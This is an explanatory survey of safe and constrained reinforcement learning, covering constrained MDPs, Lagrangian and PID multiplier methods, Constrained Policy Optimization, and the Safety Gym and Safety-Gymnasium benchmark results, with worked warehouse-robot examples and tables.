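# Safe and constrained reinforcement learning as a research community, and its relation to AI alignment research

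## Constrained decision problems and early work on safe exploration, to 2016

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, look for ways to let a system become good at a task by trial and error while keeping the harm it does within a limit, ideally during training as well as afterwards. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that the designer attaches to good behaviour. A system that has to try things to find out what they do will sometimes try something dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble widgets in a factory. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone standing nearby.

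The field's mathematics comes from operations research. It overlaps only partly with alignment research, which starts from the question of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some of the confusion between them comes from the word "safe", which can mean that average harm stays under a limit, that no harm happens at all, or that the designer's measure of harm captures what people want to avoid. A robot can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others. It might keep average harm under the limit but still hurt someone, or record no harm on a measure that omits what people wanted to avoid.

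### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries parts across a warehouse, one trip per episode. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that picks its action in each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. A fast route through an aisle where people work earns 10, and a slow route around the outside earns 4. Each trip through the aisle also forces somebody to jump aside. The designer counts such unsafe events in a separate signal, the cost, so the fast route has a cost of 1 and the slow route has a cost of 0. The designer then limits the average cost to 0.25 per trip.

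This is a very small constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to the next state. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i, for i = 1, …, k

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) its expected return, J_Ci(π) the expected total of the i-th cost, and d_i the limit on that cost. The goal of constrained RL is to learn such a policy.

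If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The limit allows p to be at most 0.25, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 5.5. The robot has to randomise to achieve this, because always taking the fast route breaks the limit and never taking it earns only 4.

### Solving a small problem exactly

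The standard reference on CMDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, but the idea is much older. In *Derman's book as inspiration*, Kallenberg (2012) dates the use of linear programming for MDPs to work by D'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne in 1960, and treats a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook as the starting point for MDPs with constraints.

The trick is to search over how often each state and action occurs, and to leave the policy for later. Let x(s,a) be the frequency with which the robot is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less according to a discount factor γ, and with all the frequencies adding up to 1. Expected return is then proportional to the sum of x(s,a) times the reward, and expected cost to the sum of x(s,a) times the cost. Both are linear in x. The frequencies also have to be physically possible, which means that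 the flow out of each state must match the flow into it:

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and P gives the transition probabilities. Add the requirement that no frequency is negative, and the cost limits (scaled by 1 − γ), and the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves. The policy then falls out by division: in state s, take action a with probability x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b). In the warehouse the program shrinks to maximising 10x_fast + 4x_slow, where the two frequencies sum to 1 and x_fast is at most 0.25.

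*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains the theory behind this. With n constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. Engineers may still dislike such a policy because random decisions are hard to account for afterwards. But requiring a deterministic policy lowers the return by 1.5 units in the warehouse, and in general even finding out whether a deterministic policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, which means no fast algorithm is known for it.

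### The Lagrangian method

Linear programming requires known transition probabilities and few enough states to list. Neither condition holds for a robot learning from camera images. The obvious substitute is to subtract a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward and run ordinary RL on the difference.

In the warehouse, the fast route then scores 10 − λ and the slow route scores 4. The fast route scores higher if λ is below 6, and the slow route does if λ is above 6. At exactly 6, both routes and every mixture of them score 4, so the score gives no reason to choose the mixture with a quarter of fast trips. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that the right weights will solve a CMDP.

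Ray, Achiam and Amodei also raise a more practical objection in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argue that a designer cannot work out the correct penalty from the safety requirement before training. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the system from learning anything. OpenAI's example is a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after paying the fines. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine.

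The Lagrangian method does this adjusting. It looks for the policy that maximises, and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimises, the quantity J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). After each round of training the multiplier moves by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it. Here is the warehouse with α = 5 and λ starting at 0, on the assumption that the robot finds the best policy for the current λ in every round.

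| Round | λ | Fast route scores | Slow route scores | Route taken | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | fast | 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 4 | fast | 1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 | slow | 0 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 4 | slow | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4 | fast | 1 | 8.75 |
| 6 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 4 | slow | 0 | 7.5 |

From round 3 on, the sequence repeats every four rounds, one of which is fast. The long-run average is therefore exactly right, although no single policy in the sequence is. A smaller α narrows the swings in λ, but the policy still jumps from one route to the other. One remedy is to average over recent policies. A robot that draws one of its last four policies at random before each trip takes the fast route a quarter of the time.

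Szepesvári found the same oscillation in a simulation with one state and two actions, and traced it to the relative speed of the two updates. The policy kept swinging between its extremes when the multiplier was updated slowly and the policy quickly, but it settled on the right mixture when the speeds were reversed. He noted that nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that used two speeds had updated the multiplier slowly, probably because this lets researchers reuse existing RL algorithms unchanged. His example is tiny and free of noise, and he had not seen a full proof that updating the multiplier faster than the policy works in general.

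The table also shows another weakness, which is that the multiplier rises only after somebody has had to jump aside, so the method has to exceed the limit during training before it can learn to stay within it. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from 2017, was designed to stay within the limit throughout training.

### Whether one reward could do the same work

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that is right, a separate cost signal may be convenient but seems unnecessary.

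Szepesvári argues that it is more than a convenience. Every ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy, but some CMDPs, including the warehouse example, have none. No reward function over the same states and actions can therefore make the quarter mixture the only best choice, because whenever the mixture is optimal, each pure route is optimal too. He concludes that the hypothesis is "limiting" for problems with constraints of this kind. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues similarly show that stationary reward functions, which do not change over time, cannot express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. The restriction to stationary rewards matters because the Lagrangian method uses a single reward at any given moment and works by changing that reward between rounds. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*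 (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than giving a plain yes or no.

Weights can fail even when the robot must always take the same route. This case matters because a warehouse robot that chooses at random whether to startle people would probably have limited practical use. If a third route has a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.2, it is the best single route within the limit. But it beats the slow route only when λ is below 5, and the fast route only when λ is above 6.25, so no weighting of reward against cost selects it. A designer could write a new reward that favors the third route, but only after working out by other means that it is the best one.

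### What a limit on the average permits

The best policy in the warehouse violates safety, in the everyday sense, on one trip in four. A limit on expected cost permits this, so it isn't a defect of the algorithm. Such a limit also ignores how the harm is spread. A cost of 25 on one trip in a hundred has the same average as a cost of 1 on one trip in four.

Researchers have therefore used other constraints. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's cost reaches some level. A limit on conditional value at risk caps the average cost over a set fraction of episodes, those with the highest costs. A hard constraint must hold at every step or in every episode. For the two original routes, these constraints lead to quite different robot behavior.

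| Constraint | Largest share of fast trips | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.25 | 25% | 5.5 |
| Probability of any cost at most 5% | 5% | 4.3 |
| Average cost over the worst tenth of trips at most 0.25 | 2.5% | 4.15 |
| No cost on any trip (hard constraint) | 0% | 4 |

When costs are never negative, an expected-cost limit of zero amounts to a hard constraint on the finished policy, but it does not constrain the trips the robot makes while still learning.

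### Exploration that the robot can undo

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), the best-known early attempt to protect the learning phase itself, defined safety without a cost signal. Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, meaning that the system can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly again after a crash. They called an exploration policy δ-safe if, when the robot is recalled at a random moment, some return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ.

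In this definition, probability covers the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings, and the robot must use a single return policy for all the possibilities. If the robot does not know whether the way back is left or right, going out is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists. A designer cannot replace the definition with a list of forbidden states, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the robot repeats it.

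Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replaced the uncertain model of the world with its average and subtracted a correction for the uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the probability of returning home. The algorithm uses linear programming to solve first an ordinary MDP for the best return policy, then a CMDP for the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above δ. Every policy that meets this condition is safe relative to the robot's beliefs, but the method also rejects some safe policies.

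They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars, built from real elevation data, for 15,000 steps. They scored the rover by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured in units of entropy. Without a safety condition, the rover got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With δ at 0.98, the strictest setting, it scored 7,680, at 0.90 it scored 12,660, and at 0.70 it scored 35,975. Some caution therefore helped exploration, because a stranded rover can't gather more information, but further caution greatly reduced the score. Planning took about 6 seconds per step at the strictest setting, against 1.6 without the condition. The rover was also given advance knowledge of which slopes it could climb, which is a strong assumption.

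Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a general definition of safety because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones, an objection they credit to Pecka and Svoboda (2014). For example, it would forbid a surgical robot from removing a tumour. The definition can also be too lenient. If the state records only the robot's position, a robot that knocks someone over and then returns to its starting point counts as safe.

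### Two families of methods

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the field's methods into those that change what the system optimises and those that change how it explores. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration as a research problem.

Changing the objective can mean adding constraints, as in a CMDP, or weighing return against risk, or judging a policy by its worst outcome. The survey illustrates worst-case reasoning with two policies. Leaving out a small term that they share, one averages a return of 311 but can fall to 44, and the other earns 310 every time. Ordinary RL picks the policy that averages 311, and a worst-case criterion picks the steady one. That looks sensible here, but worst-case learning can also give up most of the return to guard against events that hardly ever happen. About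 constrained methods García and Fernández had doubts of their own: the threshold is hard to choose, and a limit on long-run totals does not prevent a fatal mistake in the short run. (They use "hard constraint" for a floor on expected return, which in the terms used here is still a limit on an average.)

Changing exploration means guiding it with a measure of risk, or giving the system outside knowledge such as a starting policy, demonstrations, or a teacher who steps in. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition started from copies of error-free teacher policies. García and Fernández argue that some outside knowledge is necessary in dangerous environments, because a system that starts with none has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. This problem is hard to avoid, and it also applies to CMDPs, since the robot receives the cost signal for entering the aisle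 only after it has entered.

Several other techniques supply that knowledge at the moment of action. A safety layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicts to be safe. A shield blocks any action that could break a formal rule written in advance. Lyapunov methods, which come from stability proofs in control theory, maintain a bound on future cost and allow only behaviour that keeps the bound within the limit. With such a filter, the learner can attend to reward alone, as Szepesvári remarks, but whoever designs the filter must then ensure safety.

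## Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym, 2017 to 2022

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep neural network policies within the limit throughout training, which the Lagrangian method does not do. CPO was the first general-purpose method for constrained RL with a guarantee about each update. Two years later, on Safety Gym, a larger benchmark that Achiam helped build, CPO kept to the limit less well than the Lagrangian method did.

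### How a CPO update works

CPO improves a policy in small steps. Before each step, the robot collects a batch of experience under its current policy. Ideally, the next policy would have the highest return of all similar policies that meet the limit. But the direct way to check whether a policy meets the limit is to run it, and a policy that exceeds the limit does damage during the test.

CPO therefore predicts the candidate's cost from the data it already has. The prediction relies on the cost advantage A_C(s,a), which is the extra cost to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then goes back to its current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. For a candidate π, the predicted cost is

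J_C(π_old) + E[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

where the actions come from the candidate but the states come from the old policy. If the states also came from the candidate, the formula would be exact. The error arises because a robot that behaves differently ends up in different places, and the old data may contain little about them. CPO predicts the change in return in the same way.

To keep the error small, CPO searches only among candidates close to the old policy. The average KL divergence between a candidate and the old policy, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, must be at most a step size δ. The candidates within this limit form a "trust region", an idea from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm for RL without constraints.

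This problem is still too hard to solve directly for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO replaces the predictions with straight-line approximations. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and c the current cost minus the limit. The matrix H describes how fast the policy's behaviour changes as the parameters do. CPO then solves

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

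The solution has the form x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ, where λ is a multiplier on cost, as in the Lagrangian method, and κ sets the length of the step. With a single constraint, λ and κ can both be calculated by formula, so CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, whereas the Lagrangian method slightly adjusts the multiplier from the previous round.

To see the difference this makes, suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first increases return and cost by the same amount, raising the second increases only return, and the trust region allows a step of length 1.

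| Current cost | Multiplier λ | Change in first parameter | Change in second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 below the limit | 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 0.6 below the limit | 0.25 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| At the limit | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.6 above the limit | 1.75 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1.2 above the limit | no solution | −1 | 0 |

When cost is well below the limit, CPO updates the policy only to increase reward. As cost approaches the limit, CPO immediately shifts towards updates that add no cost, without needing a multiplier to build up first. In the last row, no step of length 1 can bring cost back under the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows.

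Finally, because the straight-line approximations may be wrong, a line search checks the proposed step against the original predictions and shortens it until those predictions satisfy the constraints. This check uses the same batch of data, so it can't detect errors in the predictions themselves.

### What the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues proved that one exact update from the old policy cannot push the expected cost above a certain level:

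J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

In this bound, ε is the size of the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where that is largest. As an illustration, take δ = 0.01, which is the value in their experiments, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The permitted excess over the limit is then

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

A cost of 0 or 1 per step has a discounted total of at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound permits more than this maximum, so it guarantees nothing in this case. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which widens the gap. With the same ε, the bound permits an excess of about 560, but the largest possible total is 200.

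A smaller step size would tighten the bound, but if ε stayed the same, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to bring the excess in the first example down to 1. In practice ε shrinks along with the steps, though in a large problem nobody can check every state to find out by how much. Achiam and colleagues had derived a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit, provided the first one is. It penalizes a candidate policy for its distance from the old one, and with γ close to 1 the penalty is so large that learning would be very slow. They replaced the penalty with the trust region to allow larger steps. The proof also assumes exact expectations, while the working algorithm uses only samples and approximations.

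I think the case for CPO thus has to rest on how it performs.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass and a four-legged "ant" on two tasks, Circle and Gather, and a simple humanoid on Circle only. In Circle, the robot earns the most reward by running around a circle of radius 10 or 15, but the safe area is a strip extending only 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so the robot learns where the strip ends only through the cost. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The cost limit for the point mass was 0.1, or one bomb in ten episodes.

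The Lagrangian baseline used the same trust-region steps as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the multiplier. CPO held the cost near the limit in all five combinations of agent and task, and almost exactly at it for the point mass. The baseline usually ended within the limit but sometimes exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle it roughly complied until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but substantially reduced its return.

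Another test compared CPO with fixed penalties in Ant-Circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant maximised reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. CPO automatically found a trade-off between reward and cost.

The comparison with the Lagrangian baseline was less secure. Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the baseline's multiplier. In every task except Point-Gather, they also gave both methods a safety margin called cost shaping. A second network learned to predict the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and this probability was added to the cost. The main graphs show the combined cost because the algorithms were controlling it. On the true cost for the ant, CPO came close to the limit without cost shaping, and cost shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess.

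### Safety Gym

Researchers at the time tested their algorithms on different tasks and scored them in different ways, often by looking for spikes in a graph. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in 2019 to give researchers a common test. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. Depending on the task, each robot must reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target.

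The robot must avoid forbidden circles on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has one version without obstacles and two constrained versions, one much more crowded than the other, for a total of 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

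A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe in it and 0 otherwise. Safety Gym leaves the limit to the user. For their own tests Ray and colleagues chose an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000. They scored each algorithm on three measures:

- the average return per episode
- the average cost per episode, for comparison with the limit
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps

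The cost rate measures harm during learning, which a test of the finished policy misses. A rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one.

They ranked any agent that broke the limit below every agent that met it, however much reward it earned. The table gives their averages over the 18 environments, relative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they ran without constraints. PPO is a widely used algorithm, similar to TRPO but simpler. "Violation" is the excess over the limit at the end of training, as a fraction of PPO's excess. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a learned multiplier to PPO and TRPO.

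| Algorithm | Violation | Cost rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost at least two-thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but it still exceeded the limit by 59% as much as an unconstrained agent did, so its return doesn't count under the ranking rule.

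### Why the 2017 result did not hold up

In the 2017 experiments, CPO enforced limits more reliably than a Lagrangian method, but the Safety Gym experiments found the reverse. OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's weaker performance to approximation errors and inferred that the Safety Gym environments were harder than the earlier ones.

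Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), was more specific. It reported that CPO had correctly constrained its predicted cost, so the prediction was probably at fault. This fits the way CPO works, because each update starts from the newly measured cost but does not otherwise correct for past prediction errors. A Lagrangian multiplier responds only to measured cost and keeps rising as long as that cost exceeds the limit, whatever the cause. The thesis also softened the 2017 claim to "an edge for CPO" in those particular experiments.

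The size of the gap should be treated with caution. Ray and colleagues ran only three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, and they warned against treating the results as the best each algorithm could do. They also ran CPO without its learned cost shaping, which adds a safety margin. That margin would presumably have helped, but CPO had nearly met the limits without it in 2017, so its absence seems unlikely to explain an excess this large.

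Later papers support the finding that CPO exceeds its limits. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), it exceeded them in all four test tasks, including a version of Circle. The evidence that Lagrangian methods do better is more mixed. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) reports that CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both exceeded the limit significantly with a simulated ant. In a car-driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), the two had almost identical average costs during training, 16.75 and 16.65. All three papers introduced rival algorithms, which gave the researchers less reason to tune the old ones well.

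### Safe robots that barely move

The averages over 18 environments don't show that the Lagrangian methods failed on Doggo, the hardest robot. PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian one of 0.054. Both came close to the cost limit, but a robot can easily be safe if it makes no progress on its task. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO learned to control Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods achieved worthwhile returns with the simpler Point robot, but they could not learn to walk and avoid obstacles at the same time. CPO had a return of 0.552 with Doggo but exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

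Even perfect compliance with the limit would have involved many unsafe steps, which is tolerable in a simulator but hardly so in a factory. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 allows 250,000 in a single run. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which allows 2.5 million.

Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms of this kind "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Better tuning would not remove this problem, because the algorithms learn from fresh experience and then discard it, and they build no model of the world that could predict an accident. Ray and colleagues therefore thought that methods that store past experience or learn a model were especially promising.

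In his thesis, Achiam called the hazards in Safety Gym "crude representations" of those in robotics. He wrote that the benchmark is useful for judging learning procedures, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy.

### Damping the multiplier

Because the simple Lagrangian method had done so well, fixing its oscillation was an obvious next step. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) took its solution from control engineering. The usual multiplier is in effect a running total of past excesses over the cost limit, which engineers call integral control. This total responds late and is still high when the cost has come back down to the limit, so it pushes the cost too low and then takes time to fall.

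PID control (for proportional, integral and derivative) adds two faster signals:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term responds to how far the cost is currently above or below the limit. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even below the limit, and is zero when the cost is falling. Each of the three K values sets the strength of one term.

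This example uses a limit of 25, with K_I = 0.01 and the other two strengths at 0.02. The costs are fixed in advance to show the timing, but in real training the multiplier would change them.

| Round | Cost | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term | λ, with all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
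| 5 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the integral term alone, the multiplier is still at its peak in round 5, when the cost is already back at the limit. Adding the proportional term makes the multiplier peak with the cost and then fall quickly.

In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues found that the ordinary Lagrangian method produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments. Making the multiplier learn faster could remove both, in line with Szepesvári's small simulation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes in response to noise, and returns fell. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillation while keeping returns high. In the four environments they studied in detail, it reduced total excess cost during training across a wide range of K_I. The derivative term could also prevent the initial overshoot.

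Some of these tests had looser limits than the original benchmark's 25. The limit was 50 in one Doggo task and as high as 200 in another, so the good returns there do not show that PID control had solved Doggo at a limit of 25. The comparison with the ordinary Lagrangian method is still informative because both methods had the same limits.

Other researchers have had less success with the PID method. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between it and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In the paper's car task, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72, but the 99th-percentile cost rose from 64 to 83.

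The three strengths also need tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tested four values of K_D in a box-pushing task and found violation rates from 51% to almost 100%. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several interacting constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of the ordinary and PID updates in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They ran both with ten seeds on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with two cost limits for each task. Neither update was consistently better, and their order depended on the limit. They attribute this to the tradeoff between safety and return, which varies even within one task. At some limits a slightly stricter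 requirement greatly reduces return, and at others it barely changes it. A ranking at a single limit, such as the 25 in Safety Gym, may therefore not hold at another.

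## Safety-Gymnasium, stricter constraints and language models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI built Safety Gym on mujoco-py, software that connects Python programs to the MuJoCo physics simulator. Updates and support for mujoco-py stopped after 2021, and Safety Gym was cumbersome to install. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a successor at Peking University and presented it in *Safety-Gymnasium*.

Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly and renders images about twice as fast as Safety Gym on a CPU. It keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots and adds a racing car and a four-legged ant. Some new tasks give the robot only camera images, and others have several agents controlling different parts of one body. In another set, a pair of robot hands must throw and catch a ball without bending certain finger joints too far.

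### Sixteen algorithms on one benchmark

Ji and colleagues also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and tested the algorithms in 54 environments. Of these, 40 were single-robot navigation tasks, 6 were single-robot speed-limit tasks, and 8 were multi-agent speed-limit tasks.

In a speed-limit task, the robot gets more reward by moving faster but must stay below a set speed. With single robots, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with unconstrained PPO. PPO's average cost was about 30 times the limit, so an algorithm had to cut it by almost 97% just to comply. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm met the limit on these tasks, but their table contains a few exceptions. The largest is TRPO-Lagrangian with a simulated humanoid, at 2.38 times the limit.

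Navigation was harder because the layout is random. Of the 20 navigation tasks in the table, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each finished above the limit in 12, a PID Lagrangian method in 11, and PPO-Lagrangian in 6.

| Task | Algorithm | Return, as a share of PPO's | Cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching goals | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| Car, pressing buttons | CPO | 0.08 | 1.75 |
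| Doggo, reaching goals | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With the Car robot, CPO lost 92% of the return and still exceeded the limit. The Doggo robot stayed within the limit much as it had in 2019, by making almost no progress on its task.

Results also depend on the implementation. On the Point task in the table, OpenAI's older version of PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.77 times the limit and a higher return than SafePO's version. When two versions of the same algorithm differ this much, small gaps between different algorithms are weak evidence that one is better.

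### Setting the limit to zero

Safety-Gymnasium experiments usually allow an average cost of 25 per episode. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit makes sense for costs such as wear and tear, but not for collisions with people. They set the limit to zero, which makes it a hard constraint on the finished policy.

Older algorithms work poorly with a cost limit of zero. Because cost is never negative, a Lagrangian multiplier can then only rise. If it starts too low, the robot behaves dangerously at first, and if it gets too high, the robot becomes overcautious and stays that way. CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps, which ignore reward, because almost any policy that is still learning has some cost.

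At each update, SB-TRPO computes the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows, requires only a fixed fraction of it (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. It does this by mixing two steps, one that reduces cost as fast as possible and one that raises return as fast as possible. In the earlier example with two parameters, CPO's recovery step changed the first parameter by −1 and left the second unchanged. SB-TRPO would change them by −0.75 and +0.10, so cost would fall by 0.75 instead of 1, but return would fall by only 0.65 instead of 1.

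Wagner and colleagues prove that an exact version of this update ends at zero cost, where that is possible, with the highest return achievable at zero cost. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, but the working algorithm relies on approximations. They compared the working algorithm with ten older ones, all given a cost limit of zero, on Safety-Gymnasium tasks that included the most crowded navigation courses. The table shows the comparison with CPO on four of the seven tasks.

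| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes with no violation | SB-TRPO: return | CPO: episodes with no violation | CPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point, reaching goals | 68% | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car, reaching goals | 66% | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |

SB-TRPO offers a better compromise on the two goal tasks, where CPO's negative returns suggest that the robot on balance moved away from its goals. But about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still contained a violation. Its average cost on both tasks was 18, below the usual limit of 25, so an algorithm can meet the standard limit and still be far from satisfying a hard constraint. None of the 11 algorithms came close to perfect safety on either task. The safest had no violation in 88% or 89% of episodes, but its returns were negative. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding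 separate safeguards when a robot is deployed.

### Safety during learning

SB-TRPO addresses only the safety of the finished policy. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting where any violations can be contained. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues try to keep a robot safe while it learns in the real world. García and Fernández had argued that a system with no outside knowledge must enter a bad state before it can recognise one. Wendl and colleagues supply that knowledge as a fallback policy, which performs poorly but is already safe.

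The SOOPER algorithm checks each action before the robot takes it. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following a fallback policy. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the limit is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 6, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but not 5.

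The estimate comes from a learned model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. SOOPER adds a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. The robot can try dangerous actions inside the model without causing damage. SOOPER ends a simulated episode as soon as the fallback policy would have taken over, and credits the robot with a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. Training therefore favours safe behaviour that earns more reward than the fallback.

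Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. This is stronger than a guarantee of safety at the end of training, but it still allows some violations because the limit applies to an average. The proof relies on strong assumptions. The fallback policy must be safe under every initially plausible model of the world, the uncertainty estimates must be reliable, and the physics must be reasonably smooth.

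In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on all five tasks in the main comparison. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a fallback policy from a simulator. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward and kept to the cost limit throughout.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertainty by drawing a set of plausible models and requiring the policy to stay within the cost limit in each. In three runs on a real race car, the algorithm improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average estimate had higher costs. The cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, so any limit above zero allows some contact with the tyres. The paper leaves safety in each individual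 state to future work.

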